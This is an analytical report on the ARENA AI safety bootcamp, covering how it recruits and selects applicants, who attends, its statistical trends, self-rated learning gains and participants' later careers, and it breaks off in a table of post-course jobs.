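ARENA's recruitment channels have changed much less than the wording of its calls for applicants. The calls for its second to seventh runs all appeared on the EA Forum, and ARENA cross-posted at least two of them from LessWrong. In its report on the sixth run, ARENA described its advertising channels as "relatively narrow". They included the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack groups and ARENA's own mailing list. The organisers chose these channels to reach people who already knew something about AI safety, and used them again for the next two runs.

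These channels vary in how closely they are tied to effective altruism (EA). 80,000 Hours is part of the movement, but anyone can search its job board, including people with no other contact with EA. Slack groups are harder for outsiders to find, though the ones ARENA used are about AI safety, not EA in general. The mailing list may be the easiest route for an ordinary programmer, because someone who finds the free exercises online can sign up for news of the next run without knowing anyone in the field.

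The effective altruism movement's listing of jobs and courses included ARENA's seventh, eighth and ninth runs, which shows that the people who maintain it still consider ARENA relevant to the movement's members. The listing is weaker evidence of how ARENA recruits, because its maintainers can add a course without ARENA asking them to.

In the call for its seventh run, ARENA invited people who wanted to test or suggest teaching material to write to a staff member on LessWrong or the EA Forum. For the eighth run it mentioned only LessWrong, and for the ninth it offered LessWrong or ARENA's Slack group. This is a small sign of distance from the EA Forum, but it concerns where staff read their messages and is only weak evidence of where participants come from.

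The best evidence would be a count of participants by how they first heard of ARENA. The report on the eighth run does not include one, and no such figures for earlier runs appear to be public. ARENA could collect them with a single question on the application form. It would need to publish figures for both applicants and participants, because the two groups could differ. For example, the 80,000 Hours job board might bring in half of the applicants, but few of them might pass the later stages.

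### The application form

According to its report on the fifth run, ARENA selects applicants mainly on how likely they are to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development, and on their technical aptitude for safety work, especially in programming. The first criterion is the organisers' main protection against training people for capabilities work, but it is much harder to judge than the second because applicants know which answer the organisers want.

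The form deals with this partly by testing applicants' knowledge. In the comments under the call for the fifth run, one unsuccessful applicant complained that the published requirements included little knowledge of AI safety. On the form, however, applicants had to explain how a research agenda could fail and interpret a technical paper. The applicant had needed about 30 minutes for everything else, and thought that even fairly good answers to those two questions would take hours of research.

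An ARENA staff member replied that the organisers wanted evidence of "substantial engagement with AI safety agendas", but not perfect answers. The staff member said that neither question should take hours for someone who regularly read LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical alignment research, and that 60 to 90 minutes was an estimate, not a time limit. In its next call for applications, ARENA added the requirement about understanding how to contribute, which brought the published criteria closer to what the form already tested.

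This exchange is probably better evidence of ARENA's continuing ties to its original networks than the wording of any call for applications. Applicants do not need to be effective altruists, but it helps to have spent time on LessWrong, the forum run by Lightcone, which co-organised the first MLAB. But both forums are free to read, so a software engineer with no contacts in the field can prepare by reading for a few weeks, which is usually much quicker than joining a social network.

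Knowledge of the arguments about AI risk is also an imperfect test of intentions. Someone who understands them may still take a job making models more powerful, and someone who has only just become worried may be more committed than a long-time reader. But following the research for a year shows at least some interest in it, which a statement of concern on a form does not.

An applicant to ARENA's sixth run posted a detailed log of the time they spent on the application form. ARENA had advised spending no more than 90 minutes on it, but the applicant started just after 9 p.m. and submitted it at 2:50 a.m. The questions on career plans and reasons for wanting to attend took more than three hours. A question about a technical research agenda took 43 minutes, and one about research into models that pretend to share their training goal took 31. ARENA also asked about coding experience, AI safety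 experience and the applicant's most impressive technical accomplishment, and requested a CV.

The log covers only one applicant, who was tired and unwell and expected to be slower than most. The applicant also chose to spend extra time, hoping for a small advantage, and did not blame the form. But the log shows that the 90-minute guideline favours people with a free evening, who can keep polishing their answers when someone with a job and young children may have to stop. ARENA's staff replied that they had considered shortening the form but learned something useful from nearly every part of it.

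Applicants who never attend spend a lot of time on the form between them. Even if everyone kept to 90 minutes, the 571 applications for the eighth run would have taken about 860 hours in total, or roughly 24 hours for each person selected. The form for the second and third runs took only 20 minutes, but it presumably gave the organisers less information.

### The coding test and interview

People who get past the form take a coding test. ARENA describes it as similar to LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles that many software companies use as a model for job interviews. In one well-known puzzle, the programmer must find two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Checking every pair works, but a list of 10,000 numbers has almost 50 million pairs. A better program goes through the list once, storing the numbers it has passed and checking whether the one needed to reach the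 total is among them, which takes about 10,000 steps.

Puzzles like this test whether someone can turn an idea into correct, efficient code. They require no knowledge of PyTorch or neural networks, so a software engineer who has never worked on machine learning can do well. Engineers who have recently practised for job interviews may have an advantage over scientists who write code mainly to analyse data.

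ARENA says it is not an entry-level programme and that it looks for people with strong programming skills and gaps in the parts of machine learning that matter for safety. In its fifth to eighth runs, participants rated their PyTorch skill before the course at between 4.3 and 5.1 out of 10 on average.

ARENA initially gave applicants to its fourth run five days to take the coding test, from 25 to 29 July 2024, then added three more. Applicants to the eighth run had from 19 March to 5 April 2026, which made it easier to fit the test around a job. Take-home puzzles are less informative than they were in 2023 because coding agents can now solve most of them. It is unclear whether ARENA supervises the test or has changed it in response.

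The last step is an online interview with a member of staff. For its second run, ARENA said the interview was meant to find out about applicants' backgrounds and their interest in AI safety and the course. By the fifth run, ARENA's description of the interview no longer mentioned AI safety. This probably made little difference, since the application form by then included specific questions on the subject. The interview also lets staff ask applicants to explain what they wrote, which is useful if applicants can get help from a language model in the earlier stages.

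MLAB had used the same sequence of form, tests and conversation. The main difference is that ARENA wants people who are likely to work on AI safety in technical roles, while Redwood wanted people who planned to work on alignment or in EA more generally. A future community organiser could therefore have been a good candidate for MLAB.

### Applications and offers

ARENA's reports on its fifth to eighth runs give the number of people selected and at least an approximate number of applications. The offer rate in the table is the number selected divided by the number of applications.

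| Run | Applications open | Applications | People selected | Offer rate | Selected but did not attend that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 30 January–15 February 2025 | about 350 | 33 | 9.4% | 5 |
| 6.0 | 6–21 June 2025 | about 280 | 31 | 11.1% | 4 |
| 7.0 | 30 September–18 October 2025 | about 370 | 34 | 9.2% | 9 |
| 8.0 | 24 February–8 March 2026 | 571 | 35 | 6.1% | 8 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. ARENA's report on the seventh run puts applications for the fifth at about 330, which would raise the fifth run's offer rate to 10%. The report on the eighth run lists 30 offers in its summary but 35 people selected in the main text. The higher number fits the rest of the report, which says that eight people could not attend and 27 joined. With 30 offers, the rate would be 5.3%.

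The table leaves out four participants in the seventh run whom ARENA had selected in earlier rounds but who could not attend at the time. ARENA made 34 new offers for the seventh run and nine people withdrew, leaving 25, and these four brought the total to 29.

The January 2023 camp in Cambridge had places for 16% of its applicants. Redwood did not publish the number of applications for either run of MLAB, so there is no way to tell whether ARENA is now harder to get into than MLAB was.

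Applications rose by more than half between the seventh and eighth runs, although ARENA still did not advertise to the general public and accepted applications for less than two weeks. The mailing list had grown, and more people may have become interested in AI safety. The short application period favours people who already follow the forums or receive ARENA's emails, since someone who hears about the course from a colleague after applications close has to wait for the next run.

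Participants in the eighth run rated their own skills lower before the course than those in the seventh, despite tougher competition for places, so a lower offer rate does not necessarily mean a stronger cohort. ARENA thought the ratings were lower probably because it had admitted many doctoral candidates from outside AI safety, who were especially aware of what they did not know. That explanation is plausible, but it also means self-ratings are a poor way to compare cohorts. The effect of the tougher competition would be clearer if ARENA published how many applicants each stage eliminated. Readers could then tell whether the main barrier is knowledge of AI safety, which the form tests, or programming, which the coding test covers.

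### Notice and dates

For its second run, ARENA closed applications on 5 May 2023, hoped to reply by 7 May, and started the course on 22 May. This gave successful applicants about two weeks to arrange six weeks in London. When a student asked about exams that ended on 2 June, the organisers replied that the student might be able to study the first week's material in advance and join at the start of the third week. ARENA now expects people to attend the whole course, apart from the optional first week.

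Interviews for the fourth run ended on 7 August 2024, less than four weeks before the start. Participants said that a month's notice was not enough, so ARENA increased it to about six weeks from the fifth run. That is enough time for many employees to arrange leave or work a one-month notice period, but not for someone who must give three months' notice, unless they resign before knowing whether they have a place. Applicants who need a visa also have to get it in that time.

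Of the 133 people selected in the four rounds in the table, 26 (about one in five) did not attend the run they had applied for, even with six weeks' notice. Three of them postponed from the sixth run to the seventh, and one took another job. ARENA attributes the withdrawals from the seventh and eighth runs to various personal circumstances. It has not published whether people with jobs or families were more likely to withdraw, which would show how much the timetable affects who attends.

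ARENA's sixth run had four undergraduates, while the fifth and seventh had one each. ARENA attributed the increase to the unusually strong performance of undergraduates in that selection round. The dates are another likely reason. The sixth run took place in September, before many universities start teaching. The fifth was in April and May and the seventh in January and February, and few undergraduates can leave for five weeks during term or exams.

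### Five weeks without pay

The planned stipend for ARENA's second run was $500 to $750 a week. Participants had to pay for their own accommodation from it, which would have left them little after London rent. For the third run, ARENA replaced stipends with fixed amounts for housing and travel, and in the fourth it started to provide accommodation itself.

For the third run, ARENA offered a fixed £500 for travel and £1,000 for housing, or £250 a week for the four-week course. People who lived far away were more likely to have to pay part of their fare themselves. Since the fourth run, ARENA has covered all reasonable travel costs, and the sixth cohort included people from Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea. ARENA had also announced a full-time virtual version of the third run for 20 to 40 people, with the same assessments but a lower bar for entry. Recent runs have been in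 person only.

ARENA says it does not want money to prevent anyone from attending. But besides losing income, participants may have to keep paying rent or a mortgage at home, and parents may need extra childcare. Like ARENA, MLAB did not offer a stipend, but it lasted only three weeks.

In Britain, full-time employees are entitled to 28 days of paid leave a year, including public holidays. The full ARENA course takes 25 working days, so an employee who used paid leave would have almost none left for the year. ARENA lets people miss the first week, which reduces this to 20 days, but only if they could not attend otherwise and already know the material. Most employees therefore need unpaid leave, a sympathetic employer or a gap between jobs.

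These conditions are easiest to meet for people who have savings, are between jobs, or receive a grant that continues while they are away, as some doctoral students do. They are hardest for mid-career engineers with families, even though such engineers may find the coding test easy. A stipend would help some of them, but paying 30 participants £600 a week for five weeks, for example, would add £90,000 to the cost of each run.

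## Whether later cohorts came more from software and machine learning

ARENA's published counts do not show a steady rise in participants from software careers. Experienced software engineers made up 15% to 30% of each cohort from the fourth to the eighth, with the lowest share in the eighth. Students probably make up a smaller share of a typical ARENA cohort than they did at MLAB, but many of their places have gone to people with doctorates and people already working in AI safety.

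### Occupations and degrees by run

A dash in the table means the organisers gave no figure in their text. The percentages in brackets are 95% intervals, which measure how much luck could have affected the share of software engineers.

| Run | People | Experienced software engineers | Held or pursuing a doctorate | Already in AI safety | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB1 | 28 | – | – | – | about two thirds |
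| MLAB2 (expected) | about 40 | – | – | – | about half |
| ARENA 2.0 | at least 16 | – | – | – | "many" undergraduates |
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 | 10 with over four years (17–47%) | 4 | – | – |
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 5 with over one year (8–36%) | 11 | 8 | 1 undergraduate |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 6 with over one year (11–41%) | 7 | 1 | 7, plus 4 current or recent doctoral students |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | 7 with at least one year (12–42%) | 7 | 3 | 6, plus 7 current or recent doctoral students |
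| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 4 with over one year (6–34%) | 12 | 8 | 2, plus 8 doctoral students |

Redwood Research described about two thirds of the first MLAB cohort, or roughly 19 people, as students who could not start a job straight away. Redwood did not say how many of the other nine or so were software engineers, so the share of software engineers in the cohort could have been anything from zero to about a third, or higher if some students had worked in software before. ARENA's recent share of about 20% could therefore be higher or lower than MLAB's. Redwood expected the second run to be half students and half professionals, but does not appear to have published a count afterwards.

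The early ARENA runs are no better documented. O'Rourke and McDougall mentioned that many people in the second run were undergraduates, who would not have jobs for at least another year or two. For the third run, which had 11 participants, ARENA invited people of all experience levels, including those still in school. No breakdown of participants appears to be public for the first, third or ninth run.

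A difference of one person between cohorts means little, partly because the lists contain small inconsistencies. For the seventh run, ARENA's occupation counts add up to 30 and its degree counts to 28, although 29 people took part. For the fifth run, ARENA mixed jobs with achievements, such as publishing work on AI safety, so one person could appear in several categories.

ARENA has published little about participants' ages. It reported that the youngest participant in the sixth run was an 18-year-old university student and the oldest was a 53-year-old who had worked in software development, management consulting and academia. The vast majority of the seventh cohort were between their mid-twenties and early thirties, and ARENA described the eighth as broadly similar in age.

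### Testing for a trend

Ten of the 33 participants in ARENA's fourth run were engineers. This is a count rather than an estimate, since ARENA knows who attended each run, but it is an uncertain guide to how ARENA recruits in general. The same advertising and selection could easily have produced eight engineers or thirteen, depending on who happened to apply and who was free that September.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to measure this uncertainty. If p is the share of engineers in a cohort of n people, the interval is:

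(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. In the fourth run p is 0.303 and n is 33, so the formula gives 0.324 ± 0.150, or about 17% to 47%. Across many cohorts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true long-run share. The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly for small groups. For example, only one person in the eighth run was working as a software engineer on arrival, and the simpler formula gives a lower limit below zero for that share. The Wilson interval is about 1% to 19%.

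All five intervals in the table overlap, but that alone does not rule out a difference between cohorts. The fifth to eighth runs used almost the same threshold of one year's experience, and 22 of their 110 participants, or 20%, met it. If the true share had been 20% in every run, the expected numbers meeting the threshold would have been 5.6, 5.4, 5.8 and 5.2. The actual numbers were 5, 6, 7 and 4. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 84% of the time, according to a chi-squared test, which compares actual counts with expected ones.

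The share of engineers rose from 18% to 22% and then 24% across the three middle runs. This is weak evidence of a trend, because each rise was one extra engineer and the share then fell to 15%.

These cohorts are too small to rule out a moderate change. If the true share of engineers doubled from 20% to 40% between two cohorts of 28 people, a standard test would detect the change less than half of the time. The counts therefore do not support the claim that later cohorts came more from software, but they do not prove that recruitment stayed the same.

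### The different thresholds for experience

The figures for the fourth run are not directly comparable with later ones. For that run, ARENA counted people who had spent more than four years as software engineers at "top companies". From the fifth run, it counted anyone with about a year or more of professional experience. Some of the other 23 people in the fourth run probably had between one and four years, and would have counted under the later rule.

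The fall after the fourth run was therefore probably larger than the published drop from 30% to 18%. With only the ten people ARENA counted in the fourth run, the gap between its share and the later 20% could reasonably be due to luck. If, say, five more people had met the one-year threshold, the fourth run's share would have been 45%, and the gap would be hard to attribute to luck. ARENA could settle this by applying the one-year rule to the CVs from 2024. It did say that the fifth cohort had fewer software engineers and similar professionals than the fourth, which supports a real fall between those two runs but not necessarily a lasting change in recruitment.

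A person's current job also doesn't always reflect their earlier career. Four people in the eighth run had worked as software engineers for over a year, but ARENA listed only one as a software engineer on arrival. The other three must have been doing something else, such as a doctorate or AI safety work. Someone who leaves a software company, completes a research fellowship and then attends ARENA would probably count as an AI safety participant. Years of experience are therefore a better measure of people's backgrounds than current jobs, which are more useful for learning who can take five weeks off.

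### People from machine learning and other technical jobs

ARENA's lists have no separate category for machine learning engineers, who may be among the software engineers or under "other". A broader count of people in ordinary technical careers includes software engineers, data scientists (many of whom use machine learning at work) and cybersecurity specialists. Judged by current occupation, these groups made up 10 of 27 people in the sixth run, 9 of 29 in the seventh and 2 of 26 in the eighth. The drop in the eighth run is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but part of it may come from how staff classified people, since six participants were under "other".

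If later cohorts had come more from machine learning jobs, they should have arrived knowing more about neural networks. Instead, participants' average rating of their own knowledge of the fundamentals fell from 6.8 out of 10 in both the fifth and sixth runs to 6.2 in the seventh and 5.7 in the eighth. These ratings also depend on how modest participants are.

Attendance in the optional first week is a slightly better guide, because it does not depend on a rating and the people who skip the week are mainly those who already know the material. Eight of 33 people skipped it in the fourth run, five of 28 in the fifth, four of 27 in the sixth, six of 29 in the seventh and two of 27 in the eighth. Some may have skipped it because they could not get time off, and ARENA now recommends the week even to people who know the material. Neither the ratings nor the attendance figures suggest that more participants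 are coming from careers in machine learning.

### More doctorates and fewer students

The share of participants who held or were pursuing a doctorate changed much more than software experience did. It was four of 33 in the fourth run and 11 of 28 in the fifth. If both cohorts had come from the same pool, there would have been about a 2% chance of a difference this large in either direction. The number then fell to seven in each of the next two runs before reaching 12 of 26 in the eighth, the highest share so far.

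Fewer participants now have only a bachelor's degree. In the fourth run, a bachelor's was the highest qualification for 55% of participants, or about 18 people. In the eighth, six of 26 had a bachelor's as their highest degree or were still studying for one. ARENA now counts people working towards a master's as master's-level participants, which could explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it.

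Students, from undergraduates to doctoral students, seem to make up a smaller share of ARENA's recent cohorts than of the first MLAB. They were about 34 of the 82 people in the sixth to eighth runs, or 41%, compared with roughly two thirds at MLAB. The true ARENA figure may be a little lower because two of the three lists count recent doctoral graduates with current students. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few per cent of the time.

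A student at MLAB and a doctoral student at ARENA may also be at different career stages, since an undergraduate usually has years of study left, while someone finishing a doctorate can look for a job within months. ARENA described many of the doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in its eighth run as hoping to leave academia for AI safety. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Like software engineers, they were changing careers, but from university research instead of industry.

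Eight participants in the fifth run were already in AI safety, compared with one in the sixth, three in the seventh and eight in the eighth. Changes in the definition may explain some of this variation. In its report on the fourth run, ARENA counted only people doing alignment research full-time, whether independently, as interns or as employees. Staff judged this from CVs and warned that they might have made mistakes. For the eighth run, the category also included people who had recently finished another AI safety programme or fellowship, so it could include someone who had been in the field for only a few months.

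### How the organisers explain the changes

ARENA wrote that the shift from engineers to doctorates in the fifth run "was not a deliberate choice". It suggested that the selection process may have caused the shift by favouring people who could demonstrate substantial engagement with technical AI safety. This is plausible, because a doctoral student may have months to follow a research agenda closely and an alignment researcher does so as part of the job, while an engineer at an ordinary company usually has to read about it in the evenings.

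After the fourth run, the organisers decided to select more experienced participants on average, because they wanted to help people who could contribute to AI safety very soon. That would favour those already doing alignment research, even if nobody set out to admit more people with doctorates.

The explanation based on selection fits the sixth run poorly. ARENA said it still favoured people with substantial engagement in AI safety, but the number of participants with doctorates fell from 11 to 7, the number of alignment researchers fell from 8 to 1, and four undergraduates got places. By then the organisers thought that people could show engagement in many ways and that academic seniority need not be a barrier. The same preference can therefore produce very different cohorts, depending on who applies. ARENA publishes occupations only for people who attend, so readers cannot tell whether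 the applicant pool also changed.

ARENA sometimes emphasizes software engineers more than its own counts support. In its report on the seventh run, ARENA said that "a large proportion" of the cohort were mid-career software engineers hoping to move into AI safety. The same report listed seven software engineers, or 24% of the cohort, as many as there were current or recent doctoral students. Including the data scientist and the cybersecurity specialist makes nine, still less than a third.

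"Mid-career" is also a doubtful label for that group. ARENA's threshold was only one year of experience, and most of the cohort were in their mid-twenties to early thirties. Some of the seven may have been well established, but ARENA did not publish their ages or years of experience.

In its next report, ARENA wrote that earlier runs had been "weighted towards mid-career software engineers" and that the eighth drew more on academics and people already working in AI safety. This is accurate for the eighth run. The description of the earlier runs fits the fourth, in which at least 30% had long experience in software and few had doctorates, much better than the next three, in which only 18 of 84 people had worked as software engineers for about a year or more. Staff spent five weeks with these cohorts and may have noticed something the categories miss, such as people with software experience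 who had since changed jobs. Even so, the description on its own exaggerates how many engineers took part.

### Profession and effective altruism are separate questions

A cohort with more software engineers does not necessarily depend less on effective altruism, since an engineer can also be an effective altruist. People from other fields may also come from outside the movement. A particle physicist who found ARENA's free exercises through a search engine, for example, may never have met an effective altruist.

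A cohort can include more people from ordinary software careers than the previous one and still depend more on EA for its recruits. Suppose that one cohort of 30 includes five software engineers and the next cohort of 30 includes 15. Suppose also that the ten additional engineers all found ARENA through the 80,000 Hours job board, and that they took the places of ten academics who would have found the course through its public files.

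The only occupation in the lists related to effective altruism is in the seventh run, which included one field-builder, someone who helps the movement grow. That entry describes a job, and the published figures don't show whether the other 28 people had any connection to the movement, so the share with such ties could have been anywhere from 3% to 100%.

The answer also depends on what counts as coming "through EA". Some people consider themselves effective altruists and attend a local group, while others have received a grant or careers advice from an EA organisation without joining anything. An engineer with no other tie to the movement might have seen the ninth run listed on the Opportunities Board of Effective Altruism. A participant could reasonably say that they found the course through EA but don't belong to it.

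People who were already in AI safety are also hard to classify. They are more likely than most programmers to have met effective altruists, because the two communities share funders, offices and websites. But many people now work in AI safety for other reasons, so counting all eight such participants in the eighth run as effective altruists would be a guess.

### What ARENA asks participants, and what it would need to ask

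ARENA surveys its participants before or at the start of each run and again on the last day. Its reports on the fourth to eighth runs describe questions about technical skills, teaching, the LISA office, career plans and the most valuable thing participants gained. None of the published questions is about EA or how participants first heard of the course. ARENA may have unreleased answers, since it keeps some details of its selection process private.

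The closest published question is how confident participants are that AI safety is the right field for them. The average answer before the eighth run was 7.4 out of 10, the lowest of the five cohorts, which would fit a group with more newcomers. But confidence doesn't necessarily reflect how well someone knows the field, so this question can't replace one about networks.

Besides how people first heard of ARENA, a useful survey would ask about several kinds of connection separately:

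- Where did you first come across the arguments about AI risk?
- Before applying, had you attended an EA group or event, or received advice or money from an EA organisation?
- Do you consider yourself an effective altruist?
- How many years have you worked in software, and how many in machine learning?

ARENA would do best to ask these questions before the course begins, because five weeks at LISA could change how people describe themselves. Keeping them separate from the application would also discourage people from giving the answers they think will get them a place. ARENA could then compare the answers with participants' occupations to find out, for example, how many of its software engineers had no earlier contact with the movement.

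ARENA would need to combine several cohorts to detect a change. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of participants with EA ties, it would have to compare two groups of about 97 people, or between three and four cohorts each. With three runs a year, filling both groups would take more than two years. Combining cohorts would also protect privacy, since in a single run with only four or seven software engineers, other participants might be able to work out who gave which answer.

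A comparison with the EA movement's role in MLAB would require a survey of people who attended in 2022. Redwood's published survey highlights contain no figures on EA membership, and its calls for applicants are evidence only of whom it wanted to attend. After four years, some former participants' answers about the ties they had before the course would be unreliable.

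## What participants learned and what work they went on to

ARENA surveys participants on the same skills before the course and on its last day. Since the fifth run, participants have rated their skill in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA's own staff write up the answers, and there is no comparison group of similar people who studied alone for five weeks. Redwood published no before-and-after ratings for MLAB, so the evidence on learning comes almost entirely from ARENA.

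### Self-rated skills before and after the course

The first four rows give average ratings before and after the course. The last row gives participants' average guess at how long they would have needed to learn the material alone.

| | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| RL | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
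| Evals | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| PyTorch | 5.0 → 7.4 | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Weeks to learn alone | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Ratings rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points in interpretability, RL and evals. Chance is very unlikely to explain these gains. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average for 27 people would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, a sixth of the smallest gain. Differences between cohorts are less certain. ARENA called the seventh run's results the best its current staff had achieved, but chance could explain why participants' gain in interpretability was 0.9 points larger than in the sixth run.

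The published figures contain small inconsistencies. In its report on the sixth run, ARENA gives starting averages of 3.7 for interpretability and 4.2 for evals in the summary, but 3.4 and 3.9 in the discussion of selection. The lower pair matches the fifth run's, so staff may have copied it from the earlier report by mistake.

Participants reported larger gains on specific tasks than on whole subjects. In the eighth run, according to ARENA, average confidence in building a DQN agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, and in building a PPO agent from 2.9 to 7.6. Confidence in building a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves a 10. Participants had practised these tasks in the previous few weeks, so the ratings may fall as they forget the details.

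The guesses about self-study cover the four taught weeks, including the optional one. They imply that someone working alone for four weeks would have learned about 40% of the material, and that the course provided the rest. ARENA's fourth cohort gave a similar estimate of 10.2 weeks, which assumed access to ARENA's exercises.

An estimate in weeks also assumes that people would keep studying on their own. One participant in the fifth run, who had tried the exercises at home, told ARENA that "my momentum was waning after the first week". Another, in the eighth, doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. The estimates understate what people like them gained, because without the course they would realistically have given up.

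### Why people may rate their earlier selves differently

Some participants in the sixth run told ARENA that the ratings might not capture how much they had learned, because studying had revealed gaps in their knowledge that they had not known about when they filled in the first survey.

Suppose someone has read about RL and followed one tutorial, and rates their skill at 4. Five weeks later, they have built several agents and seen how much more there is to learn. They now rate themselves at 6, but would give their earlier self only a 2. The survey records a gain of 2 points, although by their current standard they have gained 4. This is called response-shift bias because the person's standard for rating themselves shifted between the two answers.

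The survey can also overstate gains. A particle physicist surrounded by AI safety researchers might rate themselves 2 at the start, then realise that their years of mathematics justified a 4. If they finish at 6, the survey shows a gain of four points when the real gain was two.

For the seventh run, ARENA added a question about how accurately participants thought they had judged their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it and got it right. If the errors were similar in size, they would mostly cancel out in the cohort's average, but participants reported only the direction of their errors, so a few large ones could still skew it.

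When ARENA repeated the question in the eighth run, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right. A significant minority said they had underestimated themselves and only two said they had overestimated, so the reported gains for that run are probably a little too high. ARENA could measure this error more directly by asking participants on the last day to re-rate their starting skill.

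Questions about specific tasks are less affected by this bias, because building a DQN agent means much the same thing to participants before and after the course, while "expert in RL" may come to mean much more. This could be one reason the gains on tasks were larger. A simpler reason is that the course teaches those tasks and covers only part of each subject.

Participants may also give generous ratings to the people who taught and housed them for five weeks. ARENA's staff can apparently match answers to individuals, because they reported that the youngest and oldest participants in the sixth run both rated their enjoyment highly. Matching answers helps staff measure how each person changed, but it may discourage criticism.

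An independent test of skill would avoid most of these problems. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to measure how well participants did on open-ended exercises, and proposed judging capstone projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering practice. ARENA's reports on its fifth to eighth runs still rely mainly on self-ratings. A short test at the start and end of each run, such as finding the mistake in a broken attention layer, would be useful.

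### Satisfaction and what people valued most

All of these averages are out of 10. A dash means ARENA did not report a figure.

| Run | Overall enjoyment | Exercises | Teaching | Achieved own goals | Better placed to work in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.3 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| 6.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
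| 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

Participants clearly like the course, but enjoyment is a poor measure of learning. The eighth cohort rated its enjoyment half a point lower than the fifth did, yet reported almost the same gains in skill. Around ten of the eighth cohort's 26 members criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, though a similar number praised them. Pair programming divided opinion most, though many participants thought it was the best way to study the material.

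ARENA also asks participants for the most valuable thing they gained, and staff sort the answers into themes, with some answers counting under more than one. Across the sixth, seventh and eighth runs, staff counted 131 mentions: 43 of machine learning skills, 38 of personal connections, 30 of confidence to do technical safety work, 15 of career prospects and five of the capstone project. Connections and confidence together made up just over half. Skills accounted for 24% of mentions in the sixth run and 46% in the eighth.

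### Whether the exercises prepare people for research

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former participant and TA who had become a research manager at MATS, argues that ARENA teaches the wrong skills. Like MLAB's, ARENA's small exercises leave out most of the decisions that research involves. They also give little practice in setting up infrastructure or writing code with language models. The proposal calls for making the exercises an entry requirement and spending the course on four one-week research projects.

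The former TA also thought ARENA worked mainly as a signal, with other programmes treating a place on the course as evidence of ability, whatever the participant learned there. Many participants had already done safety research, and four people who had taken ARBOx, Oxford's two-week version, had gone on to competitive fellowships at Anthropic, LASR and MATS. If two weeks were enough, it was unclear what ARENA's other three weeks added.

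This is weak evidence for signalling. The former TA suspected that the four would have had a good chance of getting their fellowships anyway, but did not compare them with similar people who had not taken the course. Lester, president of the Oxford group that runs ARBOx, replied that participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 for help with technical skills, and much lower for its value as a signal. Lester also warned that ratings at the end of a course can mislead, and said a six-month follow-up was under way.

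An ARENA staff member said in the same discussion that the organisers had looked at what happened to applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a place. This is a good comparison because the two groups should be similar in ability. The staff member said attendance affected outcomes for these applicants, but acknowledged that signalling could explain the effect. ARENA has not published the analysis, so its size and the outcomes it measured are unknown.

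Another former participant, who later completed MATS, said solving the exercises had not made them a significantly better researcher. They thought coding agents could now handle many of the details the exercises cover. They most valued the confidence, the friendships, the contact with people at LISA and the validation of getting a place. They still thought most people in AI safety would be better off taking the course.

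The criticism is most convincing for people who already do research, like many in the fifth and eighth cohorts. A software engineer who has never trained a model may not be ready to design an experiment in a week. The ARENA staff member agreed that research projects would probably be more effective for people who had finished the exercises, but said most people struggle to work through the exercises alone.

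### Jobs after MLAB and the early ARENA runs

Redwood Research hired three participants and three TAs from the first run of MLAB. It also made an offer to a fourth participant, who chose an effective altruism job outside alignment. Most of the cohort were students, so Redwood probably made offers to four of the nine or so participants who were free to start work, which is a high rate.

It also partly reflects how Redwood chose the group. Redwood had watched these people program for three weeks, so it knew much more about them than a normal employer would. The course may have helped Redwood find good engineers as much as it helped them improve.

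Several participants from MLAB's first cohort were working full-time on alignment by May 2022, but there appears to be no later public count for either cohort. Few individual careers besides McDougall's are easy to follow. Rudolf Laine, a TA at the first Cambridge camp, was at Workshop Labs by autumn 2025 and gave a careers talk to ARENA's sixth cohort.

McDougall described what the five full-time participants in ARENA 1.0 had done in the following year, in the discussion under O'Rourke and McDougall's report. Some had done more than one of these things:

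- internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley
- work with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, including on recent papers
- building a community around open-source interpretability tools
- an interpretability job at EleutherAI, an open research group
- a place in SERI MATS
- a work trial at Leap Labs
- a grant for independent research on eliciting latent knowledge

This is an excellent record for five people, though McDougall was describing former students' work and did not say who had done what. A group that small is also a poor guide to how a cohort of 30 would do.

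After the second run, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA whether it could recommend anyone. OpenAI hired one participant for its DC (probably "dangerous capabilities") Evals team, and another reached the final rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Several people joined a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. Many others went back to university.

### Jobs since the fourth run

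ARENA's reports on its fourth to eighth runs give participants' plans as of the last day. The categories changed between runs and sometimes overlap, so some rows do not add up to the cohort size.

| Run | People | Confirmed full-time safety roles | In hiring processes | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | – | 24 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8, mostly held before the course | – | 19 |
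| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 23 |
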